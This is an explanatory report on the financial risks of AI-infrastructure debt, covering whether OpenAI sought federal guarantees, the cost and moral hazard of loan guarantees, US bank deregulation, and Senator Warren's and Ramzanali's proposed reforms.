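| Feature of 2008 | Does it hold for AI debt in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Investors could not tell who would bear the losses | Largely, especially for private loans |
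| Lenders repackaged loans and passed on the risk | Partly; securities backed by data centres are still a small market |
| Major financial firms had about 3% capital | No for the largest US banks; some hedge funds borrow heavily |
| Firms paid for risky long-term assets with overnight loans | Mostly no; bond funds and hedge funds are the main concern |
| Millions of households owed more than their homes were worth | No; household debt is low relative to GDP |
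| Households lost enormous wealth | Possibly; more than $20 trillion in a crash on the dot-com scale |
| Construction collapsed | Possibly, but it would be a much smaller share of output |

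## Did AI companies ask for a federal backstop?

In her April speech, Warren said that AI companies "have already lobbied the Trump administration for taxpayer funding and guarantees". This is true of OpenAI. In 2025 it asked the White House for a tax credit that would cover AI data centres and endorsed government loans and guarantees for AI infrastructure. Its finance chief then spoke in favour of a federal backstop, a government promise to absorb some losses, but took the remark back within hours. There is no public record of OpenAI asking for a rescue if it fails, and Warren has sometimes made its requests sound closer to a bailout than they were.

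People use "backstop" and "bailout" loosely for several kinds of help, which cost taxpayers money at different times.

| Kind of support | What the government does | When taxpayers lose money | What OpenAI sought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | cuts a company's tax bill when it makes a certain investment | straight away, even if the project succeeds | a credit for data centres, AI servers, grid parts and chip suppliers |
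| Direct loan | lends the money itself | if the borrower defaults | loans for manufacturers and power lines, and for AI infrastructure in general |
| Loan guarantee | promises to repay a private lender | if the borrower defaults | guarantees for manufacturers, and less clearly for data centres |
| Purchase commitment | promises to buy a product | if it has to buy more than it needs | government purchases of computing power |
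| Rescue after failure | gives or lends money to a company that cannot pay its debts | if the company never repays it | nothing on record |

### What OpenAI asked for in writing

OpenAI's first request came in March 2025, when the administration was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), writing as the company's policy chief, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that data centres need a great deal of capital, "particularly for newcomers" competing with the hyperscalers. Lehane supported three ways of raising it, and said the administration had already proposed them:

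- a sovereign wealth fund, meaning a government-owned investment fund
- "government offtake and guarantees", where offtake is an agreement to buy what a project produces, in this case computing power
- tax credits, loans and other ways for the government to provide "credit enhancement"

Credit enhancement is anything that makes a lender more confident of being repaid, and a loan guarantee is the standard example. The "guarantees" on the list may have been promises to buy computing power, since Lehane wanted them to show investors that there would be demand. With either kind of guarantee, the government would have taken on some of the risk of building data centres.

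On 27 October Lehane (2025) wrote to the same office again, with more specific requests:

- Extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to chip suppliers, grid parts, AI servers and AI data centres.
- Give grants, loans or loan guarantees to American manufacturers, for example those that make transformers or process copper and rare earths.
- Use existing federal loan and grant programmes to speed up the building of power lines.
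- Set up a national stockpile of the raw materials that AI infrastructure needs.

Only the tax credit would have gone directly to data centres. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) reported that the credit comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which made $280 billion available to the semiconductor industry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that the credit is worth 35% of what a company invests and that the administration would need Congress to expand it.

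If the whole cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified for the credit, its owner would get $3.5 billion. Companies can take the credit as cash, so even an unprofitable owner could use it. Moody's expects hyperscalers to spend $785 billion in 2026. If a third of that qualified, the credit would cost more than $90 billion for the year. OpenAI rents most of its data centres, so it would benefit mainly through lower rents.

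### The "backstop" remark

At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, discussed how to pay for AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that she was hoping for help from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources, and that she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing to happen. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar replied "Exactly," according to a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) later published.

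Late that night, Friar wrote that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that her choice of word had "muddied the point". Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports her explanation that America's strength in technology depends on government and business expanding industrial capacity together.

Friar's remark is hard to explain as one badly chosen word. She had said "guarantee" as well as "backstop", she confirmed her meaning when the interviewer checked, and the idea resembled what Lehane had endorsed in March. She was probably describing something that people at OpenAI had discussed. But she was answering an interview question, not applying for money, and she withdrew the remark the same day.

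Altman went further the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. In the full post, which CIOL reproduced, he also raised the idea that governments could build and own computing capacity for their own strategic purposes. According to The Blaze, he gave an "unequivocal no" to a bailout and said that if OpenAI "can't fix it, we should fail".

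After reporters noticed the October letter, Altman defended the tax credit. Business Day (2025) quoted him as writing on 7 November that it was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" and would help many industries. He was right that a tax credit is not a guarantee, but that doesn't make it cheaper for taxpayers.

Altman's denial also left open the possibility of indirect help. OpenAI is usually a tenant, so the borrower is often a developer or a cloud company such as Oracle. A federal guarantee for one of those companies would make OpenAI's computing power cheaper without being a guarantee to OpenAI. Warren wrote to him in January that he had turned down help for OpenAI but had not rejected loans and guarantees for the whole industry. Altman's denial is also hard to reconcile with the March letter. OpenAI may have changed its mind in the eight months between them, or Altman may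 have seen the letter as praise for the administration's own ideas.

### The administration's answer

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to Friar's remark within a day. According to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025), he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" because America had at least five companies building the most advanced models and others would replace any that failed. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials as saying that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop.

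Albergotti (2025) agreed with Sacks in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and that technology companies are not like banks. This is a good reason not to rescue an AI company for the sake of its customers. If OpenAI closed, most people who use ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Gemini within minutes. But the lenders who had paid for its data centres would still lose money, and in 2008 the government stepped in mainly to save lenders. Sacks did not say what the administration would do if an insurer or a bank had lent too much to AI companies. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reported that a resolution House Democrats drafted in October 2026 would refuse rescues to both AI companies and their lenders.

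Warren wanted a firmer commitment, so on 18 November 2025 she wrote to Sacks and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her letter, published on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), asked what help they planned to give AI companies, whether officials had discussed it with the companies, and whether anyone had drawn up plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop". FedScoop asked for comment for *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won’t bail out OpenAI*, but the White House did not respond and OpenAI pointed to Altman's post. The White House never answered the letter either, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

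The November letter contains a significant error. Warren wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government finance goods needed for national security, to "prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers". In fact, Lehane had suggested using that law for manufacturers and for the stockpile of raw materials. More transformers would help OpenAI, but also everyone else who needs a grid connection.

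Warren described the request accurately in her letter to Altman of 28 January 2026. She asked whether OpenAI stood by everything it had written in October, whether its proposed tax credit for servers would cover the chips inside them, and how much a government guarantee would cut its borrowing costs. She also asked whether the company would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She set a deadline of 13 February, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

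Warren made little use of her best evidence, the March letter. She quoted its words about tax credits and loans, but left out "guarantees" and stopped just before "credit enhancement". She asked Altman nothing about the letter, so he never had to explain in public how it fitted with his denial.

### What a guarantee is worth

A guarantee can save a borrower a lot of money even if the government never pays out. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for five years and pays only interest until the end. Lenders want 9% because they might not get their money back. With a government guarantee, they accept 5%, and the developer saves $400 million a year.

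Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer defaults before the end, and that selling the data centre would recover 40% of the loan. The expected cost to taxpayers is

0.10 × (1 − 0.40) × $10 billion = $600 million.

Over five years the developer saves $2 billion, more than three times the expected cost. Most of the difference is what private lenders charge for risk. They charge more than their average loss because defaults tend to come in bad years, when their other investments are also doing badly. With a free guarantee, taxpayers bear that risk without being paid for it. Federal budget rules generally count only the expected loss, so guarantees look cheaper to Congress than they are.

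Guaranteeing many AI loans would not spread the risk much, because the borrowers all depend on demand for AI. For ten loans like this one, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $6 billion. Taxpayers might well pay nothing, but if all ten borrowers defaulted, taxpayers would pay $60 billion, and probably more, since selling ten data centres in a slump would recover less than 40% of the debt.

The government can charge for a guarantee. A fee of 2% a year would bring in $1 billion over five years if the developer did not default, and the developer would still save $200 million a year. Whether a guarantee is a subsidy depends on the fee, which neither OpenAI in its letters nor Friar in her remark addressed.

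### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Suppose a developer can choose between two $10 billion projects and borrows the full cost. For simplicity, this example ignores interest.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Value when finished | $11 billion for certain | $16 billion or $4 billion, equally likely |
| Average value | $11 billion | $10 billion |
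| Developer's average gain | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Lender's average loss | nothing | $3 billion |

The safe project is better for the country, because the risky one is worth no more on average than it costs. But the developer prefers the risky one, since it keeps the $6 billion profit if the project succeeds and leaves the lender with the $6 billion loss if it fails. Without a guarantee, a sensible lender would refuse or charge far more, but a federal guarantee removes the lender's reason to object. The developer then builds the risky project, and taxpayers take the average loss of $3 billion.

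Lenders can behave like this without a formal promise if they expect a rescue. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply because investors assumed the government would save them, although officials denied any obligation to do so. The government did save them, so a denial like Sacks's helps only if lenders believe it.

So far, investors don't seem to expect Washington to rescue CoreWeave or Oracle. If they did, they would not have made it so expensive for the two companies to borrow in late 2026. This counts against the idea that AI companies have already made themselves too big to fail, at least in their lenders' view. OpenAI might be different, because its failure would hurt so many other companies.

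### The case for public support

Lehane's argument for public money was mostly about electricity and supply chains. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, a difference that OpenAI calls the "electron gap". American buyers often wait more than two years for critical grid equipment, and one transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete. Latitude Media reported that OpenAI wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what it added in 2024.

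Markets may well invest too little in these things. A transformer factory takes years to pay for itself, and its owner may fear that AI companies will stop buying before then. A new power line benefits homes and factories that did not pay for it. A government that shares the risk may get something useful even if the AI boom ends. It may also have security reasons for paying more than the market would, because some of the raw materials come from a few foreign suppliers, many of them Chinese. In March Lehane added that data centres in America would keep sensitive data in the country.

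The argument is weaker for data centres. Companies are already building them at a record pace with private money, so a 35% credit would partly reward them for projects they would have built anyway. The credit might help newcomers compete with the hyperscalers, as OpenAI said in March, but if it were open to everyone, the hyperscalers would get most of the money.

Warren told both the White House and Altman that tax credits and loan guarantees are "important tools" for supporting critical industries. She objects to terms under which the public bears the risk while executives and shareholders keep the profits. This objection is narrower than her speech suggests, and the government could partly resolve it by charging fees or taking shares in return for its help.

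### Support in 2026

In August 2026 a private company, Nvidia, gave OpenAI the kind of guarantee Friar had described, promising up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. If OpenAI gave up its 20-year lease, SB Energy would first look for another tenant and then try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover any shortfall against an agreed value, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the guarantee makes it easier to borrow against the lease.

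Nvidia negotiated much as a careful government should. It had considered guaranteeing the whole campus, at a cost of up to about $250 billion, but its investors were worried and it covered only the first phase. In return, it became the exclusive chip supplier for that phase. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reported that it also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia's shareholders will bear any losses from the guarantee.

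The federal government still has a large role in the project. The Energy Department owns part of the site, a former uranium-enrichment plant. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that the government also controls the power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. Land and electricity are valuable when both are scarce, but providing them does not oblige taxpayers to cover OpenAI's debts.

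Other support reaches AI companies through their suppliers. The government backed a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will supply Microsoft's data centres, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*. Taxpayers lose money only if the power company defaults, but the cheap credit helps Microsoft get electricity.

Some critics count changes in regulation as bailouts too. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief and looser rules. They count a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as covert because it would make data centres easier to build. That is a very broad use of the word "bailout", since faster permits help healthy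 companies at least as much as failing ones. Their other example is more relevant to Warren's warning. They write that the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled in the summer that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules, making risky debt easier to sell. This costs taxpayers nothing now, but it could spread losses more widely in a crash.

Altman had also proposed giving Washington 5% of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted other leading AI developers to hand over similar stakes, the *Financial Times* reported in July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). Donald Trump had called the idea of such stakes "a beautiful thing". Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, called government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax", Nusca (2026) reported in June. The plan would probably need an Act of Congress,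 according to Mint's *OpenAI mulls 5% US government stake to share AI wealth with Americans*, and some investors saw it as an attempt to win goodwill.

A stake would give the public a share of the profits, which is close to what Warren had asked Altman about in January. But it could also make a bailout more likely and Sacks's promise harder to keep. The government would lose money if OpenAI failed, and letting the company fail would be unpopular if ordinary Americans held the shares in their savings accounts, as one version of the plan proposes.

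### Was it the whole industry?

Warren spoke of "AI companies", but the evidence in her letters is about one company. Every request for public money in the January letter to Bessent that the Senate Banking Committee published comes from OpenAI. The letter also quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the possibility of "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai on "irrationality" in the boom. Both were admitting that investors might lose money, but neither was asking the government to cover the losses. Other companies have sought government land, power and contracts, and many would gain from a wider tax credit, but this does not show that they lobbied for guarantees.

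The senators also claimed that some AI companies were advocating a bailout in advance because they could see a crash coming. OpenAI had reason to worry. Warren calculated that its spending commitments exceeded its projected revenue by up to $300 billion, before counting salaries and other costs. But a company that expected to succeed would also want cheaper capital, and the reason Lehane gave in March, competition with much richer rivals, is believable. OpenAI's letters show that it wanted taxpayers to share the cost and some of the risk of the AI boom, but not that it expected the boom to end in a crash.

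## Would Warren's reforms make a crash less likely or less costly?

Senator Warren ended her April speech with five proposals for Congress, each only a sentence long. Two of them, limits on what financial firms may do and an end to bailouts, directly address debt or who pays when it isn't repaid. The other three concern the power of big technology companies, their taxes, and manufacturing jobs, and would do little to prevent a crash. Better information about private loans and more bank capital held against AI loans would probably help more, but she did not spell out either in the speech.

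Warren also said the Trump administration is adding to the danger by loosening bank rules and opening retirement accounts to private investments.

### Looser bank rules

Three federal agencies regulate banks: the Fed, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). Since late 2025 they have relaxed the rules in several ways:

- In November 2025 they eased the leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital for a bank's assets however safe those assets are. Required capital fell by less than 2% for the largest banking groups, but by more than a quarter for their deposit-taking subsidiaries.
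- In December 2025 the OCC and the FDIC withdrew guidance from 2013 that had discouraged banks from lending to companies already deep in debt, typically those owing more than six times their annual earnings.
- In March 2026 all three proposed lower capital requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) puts the cuts at 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for other large banks and 7.8% for smaller ones.
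- In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average each bank's stress-test results over two years and to invite comments on the scenarios every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.
- On 4 December 2026 regulators finished revising the ratings they use to grade the condition of banks, according to Hill (2026), in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*.

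Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the work on capital. She argues that excessive requirements stop banks from doing their basic job of lending to the real economy, according to cash.ch's *Grossbanken müssen laut Fed künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten*. The regulators also want to bring some business, especially mortgage lending, back to banks from nonbanks, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) explains. The capital rules were not yet final on 1 December, but the Fed was preparing to complete them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

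The proposed cuts to capital requirements are modest. A bank that now needs $10 billion of capital for $100 billion of loans would need $9.52 billion. If it lost $4 billion, it would have $5.52 billion left rather than $6 billion. It would still be far better capitalized than Bear Stearns, whose capital was about 3% of what it owed.

How banks use the capital they no longer need could matter more. Morgan Stanley estimates that the big banks have $175 billion more than the rules require, according to cash.ch. They could lend it or use it to buy back shares. If they paid it all out to shareholders, they would give up a cushion larger than the $100 billion they would lose if a tenth of their AI exposure went bad.

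Two of the changes affect AI lending in particular. The March proposals would lower the "risk weight" of corporate loans, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* (2026). A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when regulators work out how much capital a bank needs, so banks would need less capital for each loan to a company. The change to stress tests means that a bank's capital requirement rises more slowly when the bank quickly takes on risk. If a bank's capital ratio falls by three percentage points in one year's test and five in the next, the Fed will base the bank's requirement on four points rather than five.

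Barr was the only member of the Fed's board to vote against the March proposals. In a speech at American University, he rejected the idea that looser rules would help banks win business back from private credit. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, he said banks had committed more than $2.6 trillion of credit to nonbanks and often owned the same kinds of assets. A fire sale by private funds could therefore hurt banks through both unpaid loans and falling asset prices. He expects deregulation to give the economy a brief "sugar high" and leave it more fragile.

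Barr has the better argument on timing, because banks can raise capital cheaply in a boom and need it most in a bust. The OCC seems to share some of his concern. In November 2026 it warned banks about opaque funding, fast-ageing hardware and local opposition in AI projects (Hill, 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*). But the rule changes so far are too small to turn an AI bust into another 2008 by themselves.

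### Private investments in 401(k) accounts

In August 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to make it easier for 401(k) plans to offer private credit, private equity, property and digital assets. Employers had mostly avoided these, partly because workers can sue over high fees or badly chosen investments. Within days the Labor Department withdrew a 2021 statement that had cautioned most plans against private equity. In 2026 the department proposed a rule that would protect employers from such lawsuits if they follow a set process, which includes weighing an investment's fees, how easily savers can withdraw their money and how its managers value it.

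Warren said the administration was trying to "stuff these toxic financial products" into retirement accounts. The order does not require any plan to offer them. Its supporters point out that traditional pension funds have owned private investments for decades, and think workers with 401(k) accounts should be able to own them too.

For most savers, shares are a much bigger AI risk than private credit. Suppose someone has $60,000 of their 401(k) in a fund that tracks the US stock market. Seven technology companies make up 35% of that market, so about $21,000 is in their shares. If those shares halve in value, the saver loses $10,500. If the saver also has $5,000 in a private credit fund that has lent a fifth of its money to AI companies, and the fund loses 40% on those loans, the saver loses another $400.

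The new policy could have a larger effect on how much AI companies borrow. Americans have about $10 trillion in 401(k) plans, so each 1% that moves into private credit would give private credit funds another $100 billion to lend. That is an eighth of what Warren and her colleagues expected private credit to provide for data centres by 2028. Her warning therefore makes more sense as a warning about the supply of loans than about the typical saver's losses.

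### The five proposals

In her speech, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Warren names no bill for any of her five proposals. The table lists the closest law or bill for each.

| Proposal | Closest law or bill | Part of Warren's argument it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Structural limits on Wall Street | Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 | losses spread from AI companies to banks |
| A digital regulator | Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 | none directly; it is about market power |
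| Higher taxes on Big Tech | corporate minimum tax of 2022 | none directly; it is about public revenue |
| Chip manufacturing in America | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | none directly; it is about jobs |
| Accountability and no bailouts | Bailout Prevention Act of 2015 | companies take risks because they expect a rescue |

### Structural limits on banks

Warren wants to "restore simple structural guardrails", which most likely means something like Glass-Steagall. Structural rules govern which kinds of business a firm may combine, rather than how it manages risk.

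Glass-Steagall usually refers to four sections of the Banking Act of 1933. They separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. J. P. Morgan & Co. had to split in two, which created Morgan Stanley. Regulators, courts and Congress weakened the separation over several decades, and Congress repealed much of it in 1999. Ramzanali lists many bills to restore it, none of which advanced past introduction. Warren sponsored one in 2013 with the Republican senator John McCain, and the Republican Party's 2016 platform also called for restoring the law.

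Glass-Steagall would not have prevented much of what went wrong in 2008. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks that had never merged with a big commercial bank. AIG was an insurer. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed because of the mortgages it had made, which Glass-Steagall allowed. Citigroup is a better example for Warren because it was formed in a merger that the old law would have prohibited and later needed several rounds of government help. Warren herself told the *New York Times* columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin in 2012 that keeping Glass-Steagall probably would not have prevented the financial crisis.

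The law fits AI debt even less well, because a bank that lends to CoreWeave or to a private credit fund is doing ordinary commercial banking. Separation would affect sales of AI companies' bonds and the lending to hedge funds that worries Barr. Moving that lending to separate investment banks would keep it further from insured deposits. But those investment banks would have no deposits, so they would probably depend more on short-term borrowing, which made Lehman so fragile.

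A stricter law could limit how much banks lend to AI companies, but nonbanks might make the loans instead. The 2013 guidance on lending to heavily indebted borrowers had this effect, according to the New York Fed economists Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018). Banks made fewer of these loans, and nonbanks made more and borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund them. A limit would therefore have to cover banks' loans to private credit funds as well as their loans to AI companies.

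### A digital regulator, higher taxes and American chips

Warren's digital regulator would enforce antitrust, consumer protection and privacy laws, but it would not reduce anyone's debt. She and the Republican senator Lindsey Graham proposed a commission of this kind in 2023. It would have licensed the largest online platforms and stopped them from favouring their own products.

More competition could make some existing debt riskier. Lenders trust Alphabet and Meta largely because advertising is so profitable. Competition would be good for their customers and might discourage wasteful spending on AI, but it would also reduce the income that backs their bonds. The risk is small while their advertising profits are so large.

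The tax proposal has a similar problem, because it would reduce debt only if it persuaded companies to build less. Warren championed the 15% minimum tax that Congress imposed on very profitable corporations in 2022, but in 2025 Congress let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. A profitable company that buys $6 billion of equipment for a data centre can cut its tax bill by $1.26 billion in the first year, at the 21% corporate rate. If it had to spread the deduction over five years, it would save only about $250 million in the first year and would have to find another $1 billion, perhaps by borrowing.

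A tax reform aimed at debt would limit the deduction for interest. Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits but cannot deduct dividends. A profitable company that pays $720 million of interest in a year saves up to $151 million in tax, while a company that raised the same money by selling shares saves nothing. A smaller deduction would make borrowing less attractive for all companies, including AI companies. Warren did not propose this reform in the speech.

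Making more chips in America could create jobs and reduce dependence on Taiwan, but it would also make an AI bust more costly for the United States. If hyperscalers halved their spending, American output would drop by around 0.6% with imports absorbing half of the fall, and by around 0.9% with imports absorbing only a quarter. National security may justify that risk, but the policy does not protect the economy from a crash.

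### Accountability and no more bailouts

Warren wants to hold people who "help orchestrate" a crash accountable and to end bailouts at families' expense. She has worked with Republicans on both ideas. In 2015 she and Senator David Vitter proposed tighter limits on the Fed's emergency lending. In 2023 she co-sponsored a bill to take back several years of pay from executives of failed banks. It would not have covered the head of a neocloud or a private credit fund.

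The threat of losing pay could make executives more careful before a crash, when caution would do the most good. Prosecution can also deter fraud. According to Ramzanali, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s led to about 1,000 prosecutions and more than 800 convictions, while only one American banker went to prison over the 2008 crisis. But Ramzanali finds no evidence of criminal fraud in the AI boom today, and companies can borrow too much without breaking any law.

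A ban on bailouts would address moral hazard if lenders believed it, but they might not, because Congress can repeal its own laws in an emergency. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, although the bank was not on the official list of systemically important firms. Its shareholders got nothing. A useful law would make similar distinctions in advance. It could bar rescues of AI companies and their investors but still allow emergency loans to keep healthy banks open, since a total ban could make a panic worse.

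Ramzanali also opposes bailouts of AI companies and their lenders, but would attach conditions to any government help, such as public ownership of shares. Those conditions may be easier to keep to than a promise never to help.

### Ramzanali's more detailed list

Ramzanali's paper is much more specific than Warren's speech. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* (2026) says the paper's recommendations might prevent a crisis, but Ramzanali proposes most of them for after one. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash Now* calls them "post-AI crash reforms". Many would therefore reduce the risk of a later crash rather than the one Warren warns about.

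**Disclosure.** Ramzanali wants Congress to ban large debt deals that hide where the money comes from, stop public companies from shifting debt without disclosing it, and require public disclosure of all data-centre financing. The paper cites an estimate that tech companies have moved at least $120 billion of debt into SPVs. These rules would change little at Hyperion, because Meta already publishes the main terms, but they could reveal a lot about private loans to private developers. They would be useful before a crash, when lenders can still use the information. The main drawback is that companies would have to reveal prices and terms to their competitors.

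**A ban on circular equity** would stop chip makers and cloud companies from buying shares in their customers. Ramzanali argues that they would return the money to their own shareholders, who could still invest in AI but would spread the money over more companies. This would reduce the danger of one failure hurting a chain of suppliers and customers. But shareholders absorb losses before lenders do, so replacing shares with loans would add risk. The 14 circular deals that the IMF examined involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. If AI companies replaced all the equity with loans, the debt would rise to $950 billion. A ban would make the system safer only if AI companies found other shareholders or bought less.

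**Separating AI models from data centres.** Ramzanali calls this "a Glass-Steagall for AI". A company that develops AI models or software could not own data centres, design chips or run a cloud business, although it could still rent computing power. Some of the results would be:

- Alphabet would sell Google Cloud and its chip business.
- Amazon would separate from Amazon Web Services, its cloud business.
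- Microsoft would spin off Azure, its cloud business.
- Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers.

An independent cloud company would have less reason to build data centres just to support a parent company's AI models. Ramzanali cites IBM as a precedent. Under antitrust pressure, IBM decided in 1969 to stop bundling software with its computers, which helped create the modern software industry.

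The strongest hyperscalers can borrow cheaply because the income from all their businesses backs their debts. Breaking up Alphabet would require deciding which new company owed its bonds, and a cloud business without income from Google's search engine might get a lower credit rating. A breakup during a credit scare could cause some of the damage it is meant to prevent. It would be safer to announce the breakup years ahead and settle in advance which company takes on the old debt.

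**A public cloud.** Governments could buy data centres cheaply from bankrupt owners and let researchers use them. Ramzanali suggests giving the job to federally funded research centres, mainly the national laboratories, and warns public bidders not to push up prices. The purchases might slow a fire sale, but they would also help lenders. The data centre in the earlier example cost $100 million and had a $90 million loan from a private credit fund. If private buyers offered $30 million and the government paid $50 million, the fund's investors would lose $40 million instead of $60 million. Taxpayers would get a data centre, but many of its chips might be ageing.

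**Help for workers.** Ramzanali would raise unemployment benefits, pay them for longer and extend them to gig workers, as Congress did during the pandemic. The paper also suggests hiring unemployed software developers and designers to work for federal, state and local governments. These measures wouldn't prevent a crash, but benefits would let people who lost their jobs keep spending, which would reduce the harm to other businesses. Old computer systems delayed payments during the pandemic, so Ramzanali wants states' systems modernised now. This is one of the most useful ideas on the list because it would help in any recession. Warren's five proposals don't include anything like it.

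Ramzanali also wants Congress to end state and local subsidies for data centres. About 40 states offer them. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates 10 jobs can avoid all state and local sales taxes. Ending the subsidies would stop some marginal projects without restricting lending.

### Capital requirements and concentration limits

The IMF's proposals for capital requirements and concentration limits are less drastic than a break-up but address the problem Warren describes more directly. They would help lenders survive losses on AI debt without restricting which companies may own data centres.

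Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a neocloud and must fund $100 million of the loan with capital. Its shareholders want a 12% return, and the bank can borrow at 5%. If regulators doubled the requirement to $200 million, the bank would pay seven percentage points more on the extra $100 million, or $7 million a year. To recover that, it would have to charge the neocloud 0.7 percentage points more. The higher rate would stop a few weak projects but probably not many good ones, and the bank would have twice as much capital to absorb losses on the loan.

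Concentration limits could cap a bank's total lending to AI companies. American law already bars a national bank from lending more than 15% of its capital to one borrower, with some exceptions. But a bank with $20 billion of capital could still lend $3 billion to each of ten AI companies. If four of them defaulted and the bank recovered half of what they owed, it would lose $6 billion, or 30% of its capital. If its lending to the whole industry were limited to 50% of its capital, it could lend only $10 billion, and at the same loss rate it would lose 10% of its capital.

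A limit on lending to the AI industry as a whole would be hard to write because regulators would have to decide whether a loan to Amazon or to an electricity company counts as AI lending. Lending could also move to private funds unless similar rules applied to insurers and to banks' loans to those funds.

Some investments that ruin their first owners are valuable later, as much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s was, so stricter rules would probably prevent some useful data centres as well as wasteful ones. This objection applies to every limit on finance. It is a good reason to prefer higher capital requirements to bans, since a company with a promising project can pay slightly more to borrow but cannot get around a ban. The regulators have instead proposed reducing the capital needed for corporate loans.

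### What FSOC can already do

FSOC, the council of financial regulators that Bessent chairs, has had considerable powers since Congress created it in 2010:

- Its Office of Financial Research can demand data from financial companies, by subpoena if necessary.
- The council can recommend that regulators tighten their rules, but it cannot force them to.
- By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's, it can put a large nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision.

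The third power would not apply to Meta or CoreWeave, because their main business is not finance, but it could apply to a large insurer or private credit firm. FSOC used it on four companies after the 2008 crisis, including AIG, but none was still under that supervision by the end of 2018.

FSOC needed only the first of these powers for the investigation that Warren and her colleagues requested in January 2026, but it does not appear to have opened one. In an 8 June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren was still asking how the administration would deal with the risk from AI debt. In its November study, the Fed later answered some of her questions about the largest companies and banks, but it did not show who holds the private loans. Richter reported that Barr also thinks regulators should keep watching banks' exposure to firms with large positions in AI.

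FSOC's research office can already collect much of the data that the AI Bubble Transparency Act covers, so the bill would mainly remove Bessent's discretion over whether to collect it. The bill would do more about hidden debt, at less cost, than any other measure Warren has backed. It would let lenders and regulators see problems earlier, though it would not by itself make any loan safer.

### The prospects in Congress

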